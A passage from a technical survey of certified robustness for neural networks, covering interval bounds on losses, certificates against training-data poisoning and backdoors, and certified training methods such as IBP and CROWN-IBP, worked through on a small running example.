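| Average of separate worst cases | 0.983 | 0.430 |
| Monotone split | 1.491 | 0.832 |

The divergence is zero at the clean output and grows slowly around it, so even the exact bound over the box is nearly six times the true maximum. The average of separate worst cases is almost four times the exact bound, because the clean prediction gives classes 2 and 3 a combined weight of one third. The smoothed label gives them only a tenth, so their incompatible worst cases contribute less to the average.

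Neither of two recent distillation methods needs a bound of this kind. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* evaluates the divergence only at an attacked input, so the teacher's probabilities never enter the certified part of its loss. De Palma instead trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values just before the last affine layer, using the squared distance between the two sets of features as the loss. The teacher receives the unaltered image, so its features are constants, and the endpoint bound for squared error is exact over the box of student features.

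### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and a label with a single correct class y:

Brier score = (1 − p_y)² + Σ p_k², with the sum over the wrong classes

The Brier score ranges from 0 to 2, and forecasters use it because it rewards probabilities that are both accurate and well calibrated. It is a squared error in the probabilities, but each logit affects every term because the softmax computes each probability from all the logits.

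Raising the correct logit always lowers the score. It raises p_y and multiplies every wrong probability by the same factor below 1, so all the terms shrink. Raising a wrong logit z_j changes the score at the rate

2p_j (p_y + p_j − Σ p_k²), with this sum over all classes

which can be negative with three or more classes. Suppose class 1 is correct and p = (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The score is 1.715. The rate for class 3 is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.815) = −0.0715, so raising the third logit lowers the score. Adding log 2 to that logit, for instance, changes the probabilities to (0.048, 0.857, 0.095) and the score to 1.651. Class 3 takes its extra probability almost entirely from class 2, and two moderate errors have a smaller sum of squares than one large error.

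The rate is always positive for the wrong class with the highest probability. It is also positive for every wrong class when p_y is at least one half, because Σ p_k² is then at most p_y² + (1 − p_y)², which is no more than p_y. So if the lower bound on the correct class's probability is at least one half, the worst-case logits give an exact bound on the Brier score. With only two classes, the score is 2(1 − p_y)², so the worst-case logits always give an exact bound.

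When the direction is uncertain, the probability intervals still give a sound bound:

Brier score ≤ (1 − lower p_y)² + Σ (upper p_k)²

For the running box, this bound is 0.544. The probabilities it uses (0.435, 0.445 and 0.163) add up to 1.042 rather than 1, so no output attains the bound.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, replace each square with the straight line between its values at the two ends of the probability interval. This gives an upper bound that is linear in the probabilities and can take into account that they add up to 1. Maximising it over the intervals under that constraint gives 0.535 in the running example.

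| Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.180 |
| Adversarial | 0.295 |
| Exact over the box | 0.526 |
| Straight lines, probabilities sum to 1 | 0.535 |
| Probability intervals alone | 0.544 |

The exact value comes from the worst-case logits. The lower bound of 0.435 on p1 is below one half, so the simple rule does not apply, but p1 and p3 together stay large enough to keep both rates positive on this box. With the merged last layer, p1 is at least 0.507, so the simple rule applies and the bound on the loss drops to 0.382.

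Wei and colleagues applied their method to ensembles, which average the probabilities from several separately trained networks. Their MNIST ensemble had five networks. A solver maximised the linear bound subject to constraints that link the input to the logits and the logits to the probabilities. The table gives the average Brier score over 100 test images, followed by the lowest upper bound they obtained for each perturbation size.

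| Dataset | No perturbation | ε = 2/256 | ε = 3/256 | ε = 4/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.048 | 0.131 | 0.234 | 0.403 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.917 | 1.114 | 1.324 |

An ensemble that always gave each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 would score 0.9, which is better than the CIFAR-10 guarantees. Wei and colleagues' curved softmax bounds gave slightly lower figures than earlier linear bounds, such as 0.131 instead of 0.138 for MNIST at the smallest ε. The curved bounds also took longer to compute, about 92 seconds per MNIST image instead of 11, although the solver was a general-purpose one not tuned for this problem.

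### Confidence when the prediction is certified

A common variant of the Brier score uses only the confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class. It averages the squared difference between the confidence and a target, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) bounds this score for inputs where a certificate rules out a change of prediction. The attacker can change the confidence on these inputs but not whether the prediction is correct. The worst confidence is therefore the lower bound for a correct prediction and the upper bound for a wrong one, and the resulting bound on the score is exact for the given intervals.

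In the running example, the merged last layer certifies class 1 with a probability of at least 0.507, so the worst score is (1 − 0.507)² = 0.243. Without the certificate, this formula would be unsound, because an attacker could change the prediction and leave the network confident in the wrong class.

An attack can distort a classifier's confidence even when it cannot change the predicted class. Emde and colleagues attacked a normally trained ImageNet classifier with ε = 2/255 without changing any of its predictions. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 3.7% to 47.2%.

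Calibration error is harder to bound than the Brier score because it is not a sum over images. The usual estimate sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Changing a prediction's confidence can move it into another bin, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Emde and colleagues therefore write the worst case as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each prediction and bin. They solve it only approximately, so the result is an estimate of the worst case, not a guarantee.

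### Overlap of predicted and true rectangles

An object detector marks the position of an object with a rectangle. Its four outputs are the rectangle's left, bottom, right and top edges. The usual measure of quality is intersection over union (IoU), also called box overlap:

IoU = area of the intersection / (predicted area + true area − area of the intersection)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when two rectangles match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. The loss is 1 − IoU, so the attacker wants the lowest IoU.

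Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, work out how IoU varies when the true rectangle is fixed. Moving the right edge of the predicted rectangle outwards raises the IoU until the edge reaches its true position, because the intersection grows in greater proportion than the union. Beyond that point, only the union grows, and the IoU falls. For every edge, the IoU peaks at the true position, wherever the other edges are, so the lowest IoU always occurs at one of the 16 combinations of interval endpoints. The highest IoU occurs when each edge is as close to its true position as its interval allows.

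If an edge's interval does not contain the true edge, the end further from the true edge gives the lower IoU. Otherwise either end could give the lower IoU, and which one does can depend on the other edges. For example, suppose the true rectangle is a square with sides from 0 to 4, and each predicted edge can be up to 0.5 from the true edge in either direction. The smallest predicted square, 3 by 3, has an IoU of 9/16 = 0.563. The largest, 5 by 5, has an IoU of 16/25 = 0.64. Sliding the true square down and to the left by 0.5 gives 0.620. Every other combination of ends also gives an IoU above 0.563, so 9/16 is the exact minimum.

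The printed formula for the minimum appears to compare only two points, one with all four edges at their lower bounds and one with all four at their upper bounds. These two diagonal shifts would give 0.620, which is not a sound lower bound. The accompanying text correctly refers to the vertices of the whole region. Cohen and colleagues also set the minimum to 0 if the intervals allow the right edge to meet or pass the left, or the top edge to meet or pass the bottom, since the predicted rectangle can then collapse.

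The baseline applies interval arithmetic to each step of the IoU formula. In the example, the intersection lies between 9 and 16 and the predicted area between 9 and 25, so the lower bound is 9/(25 + 16 − 9) = 0.281. This bound is loose because it treats the predicted rectangle as small in the numerator and large in the denominator, which is impossible for a single rectangle. The exact bound proves that the IoU is at least 0.5, a common threshold for an acceptable detection, but the baseline doesn't. The baseline formula printed in the paper also has plus signs before the intersection terms in the denominators, where the definition of IoU requires minus signs. This error keeps the lower bound sound but reduces it to 0.158. If the code follows the printed formula, the comparison below exaggerates the advantage of the exact method.

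Cohen and colleagues tested both bounds on detectors for handwritten digits and for airport runways seen from an approaching aircraft, using 40 images for each. They computed the edge intervals with CROWN, which traces linear bounds back through the network, or with CROWN-IBP, which saves time by using interval arithmetic for the hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of images with a proven IoU of at least 0.5 under changes of up to ε per pixel.

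| Task and ε | Baseline, CROWN-IBP | Baseline, CROWN | Exact IoU, CROWN-IBP | Exact IoU, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.0002 | 76.9 | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Digits, 0.0004 | 0 | 0 | 35.9 | 66.6 |
| Runways, 0.0004 | 0 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 97.2 |
| Runways, 0.0006 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 75.0 |
| Runways, 0.0008 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.8 |

For the runway detector at ε = 0.0004, making the final step exact raises the share of images certified from a quarter to nearly all. The final step takes negligible time compared with computing the intervals. But an exact final step can't make up for intervals that are too wide, and plain IBP certified no images with either formula. The perturbations are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0004 is about a tenth of the gap between adjacent brightness levels in a normal 256-level image.

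The detectors in these tests output a single rectangle. Many detectors propose several and keep the one with the highest score, so a certificate for them would also have to show that the attacker can't change which rectangle is kept. Cohen and colleagues suggest training detectors on the exact bound, but leave this for future work.

### A maximum inside the interval

For all the losses so far, some corner of the output box attains the highest loss. This fails for some losses on angles. A network that predicts a direction z should incur no loss for being off by a full turn, so a natural loss is

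1 − cos(z − t)

which is 0 when z points in the target direction t and 2 when it points the opposite way. Past the opposite direction, the prediction starts to approach the target from the other side, and the loss falls again.

Suppose z1 in the running network is an angle in radians and the target is −1. IBP puts z1 between 1.4 and 2.4, and the losses at those endpoints are 1.737 and 1.967. The clean output, z1 = 2, already has a loss of 1.990, so using the larger endpoint loss as an upper bound is unsound. The loss reaches its maximum of 2 inside the interval, at z1 = π − 1 ≈ 2.142.

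Including the turning point fixes this. Let D be the angle between the centre of the interval and the target, measured the shorter way round, and let r be the interval's radius. The exact bound is 2 if D + r is at least π, and 1 − cos(D + r) otherwise. Here D + r = 2.9 + 0.5 = 3.4, which exceeds π, so the bound is 2. The attacker can reach a loss of 2 here, because the true range of z1, from 1.6 to 2.4, also contains 2.142.

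## Loss bounds when training data or weights are uncertain

The bounds so far assume that we know the network's weights. We don't if an attacker may have tampered with the training data (data poisoning), because each version of the data leads to different weights. But if we can find, for each weight, an interval containing every value that training could have produced, interval arithmetic still gives an output box, and we can bound the loss from that box as before. The hard part is finding these intervals, which requires bounds on the gradient of the loss.

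### Interval weights

An affine layer now multiplies intervals by intervals. For two numbers, the lowest and highest products are among the four products of endpoints. For whole matrices, Lorenz and colleagues use a faster rule in FullCert, their method for certifying training and prediction together. If the weights have centre M and radius R, and the incoming box has centre μ and radius r, then apart from the bias

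new centre = Mμ

new radius = (|M| + R)r + R|μ|

When R = 0, this is the IBP rule. Otherwise it can be slightly loose. For example, if each of the six last-layer weights in the running example's network can be off by 0.1, the rule gives [1.26, 2.54] for z1, while the endpoint products give the tighter interval [1.30, 2.52].

With endpoint products, the full output box is [1.30, 2.52] × [0.72, 1.54] × [−0.12, 0.34]. The worst-case logits are (1.30, 1.54, 0.34), and the cross-entropy bound rises from 0.833 to 0.976. If the input is fixed at (0.5, 0.5) and only these weights vary, the bound is 0.479, which is the true maximum because each weight affects only one logit.

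Methods tighter than IBP lose some of their advantage when weights are intervals. CROWN uses either an upper or a lower line for each activation, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, but an interval weight may have either sign. Sosnin and colleagues use a constant bound when the sign is ambiguous. They found CROWN tighter for deeper networks but IBP sometimes tighter for shallow, wide ones, so they compute both and keep the tighter bound for each weight.

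### Intervals for the loss gradient

Training moves each weight against the gradient of the loss, so an attacker who changes the gradient changes the weights. Calculating the gradient starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to each output.

For cross-entropy this derivative is the probability minus the label, pᵢ − yᵢ, so the tight softmax bounds on pᵢ give its interval directly. If the attacker may also change the label, yᵢ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the interval runs from lower pᵢ − 1 to upper pᵢ. On the running output box with class 1 correct:

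| Output | Clean gradient | Label known | Label may be flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | −0.335 | [−0.565, −0.226] | [−0.565, 0.774] |
| z2 | 0.245 | [0.154, 0.445] | [−0.846, 0.445] |
| z3 | 0.090 | [0.062, 0.163] | [−0.938, 0.163] |

With the label known, each interval is exact for its own output, and training is certain to push z1 up. The looser term-by-term softmax bounds would give [−0.751, 0.514] for z1, which would not determine whether training pushes z1 up or down. An uncertain label also leaves the direction undetermined, because it adds 1 to the width of every interval.

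Squared error is simpler because its derivative, 2(z − t), rises with z and falls with t. For z1 in [1.4, 2.4] and target 2, the derivative lies in [−1.2, 0.8]. If the target may also move by up to 0.1 in either direction, the interval widens to [−1.4, 1.0].

The two-class hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yz), where z is the score and y is 1 or −1. Its derivative with respect to z is −y when yz is below 1 and 0 when yz is above 1. If z1 is the score and y = 1, the derivative is 0 over the whole interval [1.4, 2.4], so changing this input cannot affect the next training step. A score in [0.8, 1.4] would give the derivative interval [−1, 0]. If the attacker can flip the label of the first example to −1, its derivative could also be 1, so its derivative interval becomes [0, 1].

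Sosnin and colleagues saw the effect of the wide label intervals in a small classification problem, where allowing five flipped labels loosened the certificate about as much as allowing small changes to the features of 200 examples. In regression, a label change has less effect than a feature change of the same size, because the label enters only the backward pass.

### One step of Abstract Gradient Training

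Sosnin and colleagues call their method Abstract Gradient Training (AGT). It assumes that the attacker cannot change the initial weights, the order of the data, or settings such as the learning rate, so every weight interval starts with width zero. Each step then has four parts:

1. Compute an output box for each training example from the intervals on its features and on the weights.
2. Compute the interval for the loss gradient at the outputs.
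3. Pass this interval back through the layers with interval multiplication. An undecided ReLU has a derivative between 0 and 1.
4. Combine the examples' gradient intervals into an interval for the average gradient, and update each weight's interval.

With learning rate α, the update is

new lower bound = old lower bound − α × (upper bound on the average gradient)

new upper bound = old upper bound − α × (lower bound on the average gradient)

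In the running network, the weight from h1 to z1 starts at exactly 2. Its gradient is (p1 − 1)h1, which is −0.335 on clean data. If the attacker may move each input coordinate by up to 0.1, interval arithmetic bounds the gradient by [−0.565, −0.226] × [0.8, 1.2] = [−0.679, −0.181], but its true range is [−0.429, −0.316]. The lower bound is too low because it combines h1 = 1.2 with p1 = 0.435, which requires h1 = 0.8.

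Suppose a batch contains ten copies of this example. In FullCert, the attacker may alter every training input slightly, so with α = 0.1 the new weight lies in [2.018, 2.068]. AGT can also limit the attacker to n examples. It sums the gradient bounds for unaltered examples, then adds the n largest increases that an alteration could cause. With n = 1, the average gradient lies in [−0.369, −0.319] and the new weight lies in [2.032, 2.037], an interval one tenth as wide as FullCert's.

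The combination rule depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can remove up to n examples, the highest possible average leaves out the n with the smallest gradients. If the attacker can substitute arbitrary examples, even one could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so training must clip every gradient entry to the range from −κ to κ. Each substituted example then contributes at most κ to the sum. In the batch of ten, one substitution with κ = 1 gives an average between −0.401 and −0.201.

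All these rules consider the worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all the weights. AGT also assumes the attacker can alter n examples in every batch, but a guarantee for the whole dataset covers only n altered examples in total, since all n might fall in one batch.

### Why the intervals widen

The update subtracts one interval from another, so the width of a weight's interval grows by α times the width of its gradient interval. The width can never shrink, even when ordinary training would reduce the effect of an early disturbance.

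A model with one weight θ and loss (θ − t)² shows the problem. With α = 0.1, a training step gives θ − 0.2(θ − t) = 0.8θ + 0.2t, so any two starting weights move 20% closer together at each step. The interval update treats the two occurrences of θ as independent, which makes the interval 20% wider. After ten steps, the true range is 0.107 times its original width, while the computed interval is 6.19 times the original width. For this model we could avoid the problem by computing the update as 0.8θ + 0.2t, where θ occurs once, but the gradient of a network has no such form.

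Sosnin and colleagues measured how much precision this loses. They trained a ten-weight classifier with hinge loss on 128 points for 14 steps, and let the attacker flip one label. They compared interval arithmetic with solvers that bound either one step at a time or all 14 together. The table gives the summed width of the weight intervals, with the running time in seconds in brackets.

| Method | One step at a time | All steps together |
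|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 (2.2) | – |
| Linear relaxation | 311.3 (66) | 207.7 (157) |
| Exact constraints | 198.5 (290) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Retraining with every possible flip confirmed that the last method's final bounds are tight for each weight. Even exact constraints leave a width of 198.5 if the solver puts a new box around the weights after each step. Most of the excess width therefore comes from losing the relations between weights from one step to the next. But the exact method took almost an hour for ten weights, and it cannot represent cross-entropy exactly.

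### Certificates for poisoned data

After training, the test for certifying a prediction is the same as before, except that the output box now covers the outputs for all weights in their intervals. A backdoor attack also changes the test input to trigger behaviour planted during training, so the certificate must include an interval for that input too. FullCert covers changes to both the training data and the test input. Lorenz and colleagues contrast its deterministic guarantee with the probabilistic guarantee of an earlier method, which used 100 black-and-white digits from two MNIST classes and covered changes to two pixels across all training images and the test image.

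For larger networks, Sosnin and colleagues used interval-based AGT, which usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. They trained a regression network on batches of 10,000 examples to predict household electricity use, and the endpoint bound gave a certified limit on its squared error. The limit remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples. It was looser with larger networks and higher learning rates, and tighter with larger batches, because a fixed number of altered examples makes up a smaller share of a larger batch.

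Cross-entropy with many classes was harder. On MNIST with flipped labels, each image was first reduced to 32 numbers, which is sound because the attacker cannot change the images. AGT's certified accuracy exceeded that of randomized smoothing, an earlier method, only when few labels were flipped. Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the data among many models and combines their predictions, did better in every case, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while AGT took a few seconds.

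Another experiment simulated adding a new disease to a classifier of retinal scans. The network had already learned to separate healthy scans from two kinds of abnormal ones. Its last layer was then retrained on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them scans of the new disease that an attacker might have altered. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch, or 20% of the new scans, could be wrong. When pixels could be altered instead, a change of 0.02 in about 500 scans was enough to push it below that level. Backdoors were a more serious problem, because a change of 0.009 at test time reduced certified accuracy to below 50% even without poisoning.

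*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same weight intervals to protect privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a released prediction can reveal about any one person in the training data, usually by adding random noise. The standard amount of noise is set as if replacing one person's data could always flip the prediction. If AGT proves that a prediction stays the same after any n replacements, the smooth sensitivity, the measure used to set the noise, falls from 1 to at most exp(−βn), where β depends on the required privacy. For example, with β = 1/3 and n = 15 it is at most 0.007. Across financial, medical and text datasets, the method reduced the noise by up to a factor of ten and in some cases raised accuracy by more than 25%.

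### Updates that keep performance above a floor

AGT starts from possible changes to the data and finds the weights they can lead to. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead start from a required level of performance, such as 90% accuracy on an existing task, and look for the largest region of weights around the current ones that is certain to meet it. Moving the weights to the nearest point in this region after an update then guarantees the required performance, whatever data or algorithm produced the update.

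In the running network, the clean input gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so the logits equal the three weights from h1, which are 2, 1 and 0. Class 1 keeps the highest score if its weight stays at or above 1.6 and the other two stay at or below 1.5. If an update lowers the first weight to 1.2, the method moves it back up to 1.6. A lower limit of 1.9 for class 1 and an upper limit of 1.8 for the others would also work, and would leave more room for a new task that needs a higher score for class 2. So the largest region is not always the most useful. The method can favour regions that leave free the weights that matter little to the old task, or use a few examples of the new task to find helpful directions.

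An algorithm finds a region by alternating between enlarging it and penalising violations of the performance requirement. When a network learns several tasks in sequence, its weights have to stay in the overlap of the regions for all earlier tasks. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because accuracy on future data has to be estimated from a finite sample. It also doesn't cover performance on the new task, and leaving the weights unchanged would satisfy it. In tests on image classification, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages, the method matched or beat heuristic ways of preventing a network from forgetting old tasks.

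### Generalisation bounds

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's expected loss on new data and its average loss on the training data. One way to bound this gap uses stability, which measures how much the loss on an example can change when one training example is replaced. Proofs of stability usually need assumptions that neural networks violate, or give bounds too large to be informative. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) instead uses AGT to certify stability for the particular training set used.

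This calculation needs both lower and upper bounds on the loss. Suppose AGT shows that replacing one training example moves each last-layer weight of the example network by at most 0.1. On the clean input, the loss then lies between 0.345 and 0.479. The current loss is 0.408, so the replacement changes it by at most 0.071. If the old and new weights are both known only to lie in the intervals, the two losses can differ by up to 0.134.

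Stability on one training set does not by itself bound the expected gap, which is an average over all training sets that might have been drawn. The paper therefore also considers training sets that differ from the observed one in k examples, and multiplies their stability values by exp(−βk). If B is an upper bound on all these products and n is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

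expected gap ≤ B · exp(β√(n log(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8)

With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.85 for every n, so the bound shrinks with more data if B does. If the stability value is at most C/n for every training set, as in classical analyses, the bound falls in proportion to 1/n. If the stability value instead grows linearly with the number of replaced examples, the bound falls in proportion to 1/√n. Neither rate includes the slack in AGT's intervals.

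In experiments ranging from toy datasets to classifiers on top of large language models, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds and competitive with numerical estimates that offer no guarantee. The theorem limits the gap averaged over possible training sets, and the paper outlines only a looser bound for a particular trained model.

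## Training a network on the bound

For a network trained in the usual way, the interval bound on the adversarial loss is normally too high to be informative. Training on the bound narrows the intervals, and the bound can then come close to the true error rate. This training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and much of the work since 2018 has been on recovering that accuracy.

### How minimising the bound changes the weights

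IBP is loose when contributions of opposite sign cancel in the network but not in the interval calculation. Mao and colleagues measure this by tightness, the radius of the smallest box around the reachable outputs divided by the radius of the IBP box. A tightness of 1 means that the IBP box is as small as possible. For a two-layer linear network with random Gaussian weights and d hidden units, their formula for the ratio of the expected radii is close to √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 units. With six layers of that width, the ratio falls to at most 0.056³, so the IBP box is more than 5,000 times as wide as it needs to be. Smaller initial weights don't help, because they shrink both boxes by the same factor.

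The running network shows what training on the bound can do about this. Let w be the weight from h2 to z1, which is −1 in the original network. At the original input h2 is 0, so w does not affect the clean loss, and ordinary training on this input would leave it unchanged. But h2 can reach 0.2 in the hidden box. For w up to 1, merging the last layer with the subtraction gives these bounds:

z2 − z1 ≤ −0.8 + 0.2(1 − w)

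z3 − z1 ≤ −1.6 + 0.2(1 − w)

Raising w lowers both of them, with the following effect on cross-entropy:

| w | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.408 | 0.560 | 0.679 |
| 0 | 0.408 | 0.502 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.502 | 0.502 |

At w = 1 all three logits rise equally with h2, so h2 cancels in the score differences and the bound is exact. Raising w from −1 to 0 makes the network more robust, but raising it from 0 to 1 only makes its robustness easier to prove.

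Here the improvement has no downside, but in general, making IBP exact restricts a network a lot. Mao and colleagues prove that for a two-layer linear network, IBP gives the smallest possible output box for every input box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, the products of weights along all the paths between them have the same sign, ignoring zeros. If no weight is zero, this condition also restricts the overall map from inputs to outputs. With ten inputs and ten outputs, one can freely choose the signs of only 19 of the 100 entries in the map's matrix.

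### Gowal and colleagues' objective

Gowal and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

loss = κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the worst-case logits)

In the original running network, with κ = ½ and the merged last layer, this is ½ · 0.408 + ½ · 0.679 = 0.543.

During training, the weight κ falls slowly from 1 to ½, so the network learns to classify unaltered images first. The perturbation size ε grows from 0, where the two losses are equal, to its final value, so the network can adapt to slightly wider boxes at each stage instead of starting with very loose bounds. Gowal and colleagues found the schedule for ε necessary. They also found that robustness carried over better to new images when ε was larger in training than in testing, and that cross-entropy gave higher certified accuracy than a hinge loss on each score difference.

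Gowal and colleagues report verified error, the percentage of test images without a certificate. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 it fell from 19.32%, the best earlier result, to 8.05%, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 it fell from 78.22% to 67.96%. These figures come from an exact solver rather than the interval bound. When the solver ran out of time on an image, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error. They chose an exact solver because a network trained on one kind of bound is often easy to certify only with that bound, which would distort comparisons between methods.

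They also computed the verified error with IBP alone. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Dataset and ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error, exact solver | Verified error, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06 | 2.11 | 2.23 | 2.92 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66 | 6.12 | 8.05 | 8.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84 | 45.09 | 49.98 | 55.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51 | 65.23 | 67.96 | 68.44 |

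At the larger perturbations, the exact solver certified less than half a percentage point more images than IBP, so training had removed nearly all of the slack that matters for certification. But the CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 misclassified half of the unaltered images, compared with 16.66% for a network trained the ordinary way. IBP training beat a later version of Wong and Kolter's method in every setting except the small perturbation on CIFAR-10, where that method had a verified error of 46.11%.

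IBP was faster than the other two methods of robust training it was compared with. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with training on seven-step PGD attacks, and two minutes with the later version of Wong and Kolter's method. This speed made IBP practical for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The verified error there was 93.87% at ε = 1/255, while random guessing would give 99.9%. The clean error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% for ordinary training.

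### CROWN-IBP and unstable early training

Even with these schedules, IBP training is sensitive to its settings, because the bounds are loosest at the beginning, when the weights are still close to random. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, report that training on the IBP bound alone often diverges. Their remedy, CROWN-IBP, starts with a tighter bound and moves gradually to the interval bound. For each score difference it uses

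D = (1 − β) · (IBP bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound)

and β usually falls from 1 to 0 while ε grows. Since both bounds are sound, so is any weighted average of them, and the loss computed from D is still an upper bound on the adversarial loss. In the running network, the cross-entropy bound is 0.585 at β = 1, 0.631 at β = ½ and 0.679 at β = 0.

Because IBP supplies the hidden-layer intervals, CROWN-IBP needs only one backward pass per class, whereas full CROWN also needs one for every hidden unit.

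Zhang and colleagues computed their verified errors with IBP or CROWN-IBP bounds, so the fair comparison is with the IBP column above. CROWN-IBP training lowered the verified error from 8.21% to 7.02% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 68.44% to 66.94% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they kept β at 1 throughout, it lowered the error from 55.88% to 46.03%. It also improved the trade-off with clean accuracy. At a verified error of 70% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the clean error was roughly 45% with CROWN-IBP and 55% with IBP.

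Shi and colleagues (2021) later simplified the procedure by dropping the schedules for κ and β. They also shortened training considerably by normalising the activations, choosing initial weights to suit IBP, and adding a penalty that limits how wide the bounds get. Most current methods are still based on their procedure.

### Why looser bounds can train better

CROWN-IBP ends training on the looser of its two bounds, even though, for a given network, a tighter bound is closer to the loss we want to minimise. IBP, the least precise of the common methods, has repeatedly produced better networks than tighter relaxations have. Jovanović and colleagues investigated this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). According to Mao and colleagues' summary, they found that more precise bounds lead to harder optimisation problems. De Palma attributes the success of loose bounds to their relative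 smoothness and continuity.

CROWN, for example, gives bounds that are not continuous in the network's weights. For an undecided ReLU with input t between l and u, it uses t as the lower limit on the output when u is larger than |l|, because the line t then fits the ReLU's graph better overall, and 0 otherwise. If l = −1, the lower bound on the ReLU's output drops from 0 to −1 as u passes 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. The IBP bounds are max(0, l) and max(0, u), which change continuously.

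The same example shows how a usually tighter method can be looser than IBP on a particular network. A ReLU's output is never negative, and neither is IBP's lower bound on it, but CROWN's line can fall below zero. Training with IBP can produce networks on which IBP gives the tighter bound. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3, the network's verified error was 10.68% according to IBP, 65.26% according to CROWN and 97.77% according to Wong and Kolter's relaxation.

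Zhang and colleagues conjecture that another reason linear relaxations train badly at large ε is that they restrict the weights too much. In a small MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the size of the weights in the layer they tracked stayed flat until ε reached about 0.2, then began to fall as the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing.

### What theory and measurement say about tightness

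Mao and colleagues prove that IBP training increases tightness in linear networks under certain conditions. The main condition is that changing the weights affects the smallest box sufficiently less than it affects the IBP box. A small step that lowers the extra loss from the perturbation then cannot, to first order, lower tightness. They checked their proofs in Lean.

Results proved for linear networks may not hold for ReLU networks, so they also measured tightness in trained ReLU networks. Finding the smallest box exactly is infeasible for a large ReLU network, so they compared how fast the two boxes grow around an input while the perturbation is too small to switch any ReLU on or off. On a small MNIST network, this estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value for ε up to 0.05.

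On CIFAR-10, IBP training increased the tightness of a small convolutional network as ε grew, to as much as 0.98, while training on PGD attacks barely changed it. For ε below about 0.005, the restrictions needed for tight bounds reduced both certified and clean accuracy. Above about 0.01, tighter bounds made enough additional images certifiable to outweigh this reduction.

IBP seems to suit wide networks better than deep ones. Tightness at the start of training falls exponentially with depth but only with the square root of width. In the experiments, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell as depth increased, but it kept rising as width increased to 16 times the usual, though with diminishing returns.

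Mao and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and colleagues (2022) that IBP training converges to a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough. The proof concerns the training objective, not how many new images the network will classify correctly or certify. Baader and colleagues (2020) showed that ReLU networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but they did not show that training will find such a network.

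### Losses between the attack and the bound

If requiring tight intervals reduces accuracy too much, one option is to relax the requirement. A network does not have to be certifiable with IBP if a stronger verifier will check it after training, so the training loss does not have to be an upper bound on the adversarial loss. For this reason, most leading methods no longer use a sound bound during training.

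SABR (Müller et al., 2023) runs IBP on a box smaller than the full perturbation set. It first attacks the input, then places a box of radius λε around the attacked input, shifted if needed to stay inside the perturbation set. At λ = 1 this is IBP training, and at λ = 0 it is training on the attack alone. For values in between, the box covers only part of the perturbation set, so the computed loss can be lower than the true maximum over the whole set.

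De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argue that what matters is having one parameter that moves the loss continuously from the attacked loss to the interval bound. They call a loss expressive if it equals the attacked loss at α = 0 and the bound at α = 1, and increases continuously in between. SABR qualifies, with λ as the parameter. So does a plain weighted average, which they call MTL-IBP:

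loss = (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input) + α · (loss at the worst-case logits)

This is close to Gowal and colleagues' objective, but it uses the attacked loss instead of the clean loss and a constant weight that has to be tuned. Two variants combine the attack and the interval bounds differently. CC-IBP averages the score differences at the attacked input with their interval bounds, then applies the loss. Exp-IBP raises the two losses to the powers 1 − α and α, then multiplies them.

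Suppose a one-step attack on the running network starts at the original input. The input to the ReLU at h2 is exactly 0 there, and software usually treats the ReLU's slope at that point as 0, so h2 doesn't affect the attack's gradient and the attack ends at (0.4, 0.4). The attacked loss is 0.502, below the adversarial loss of 0.560.

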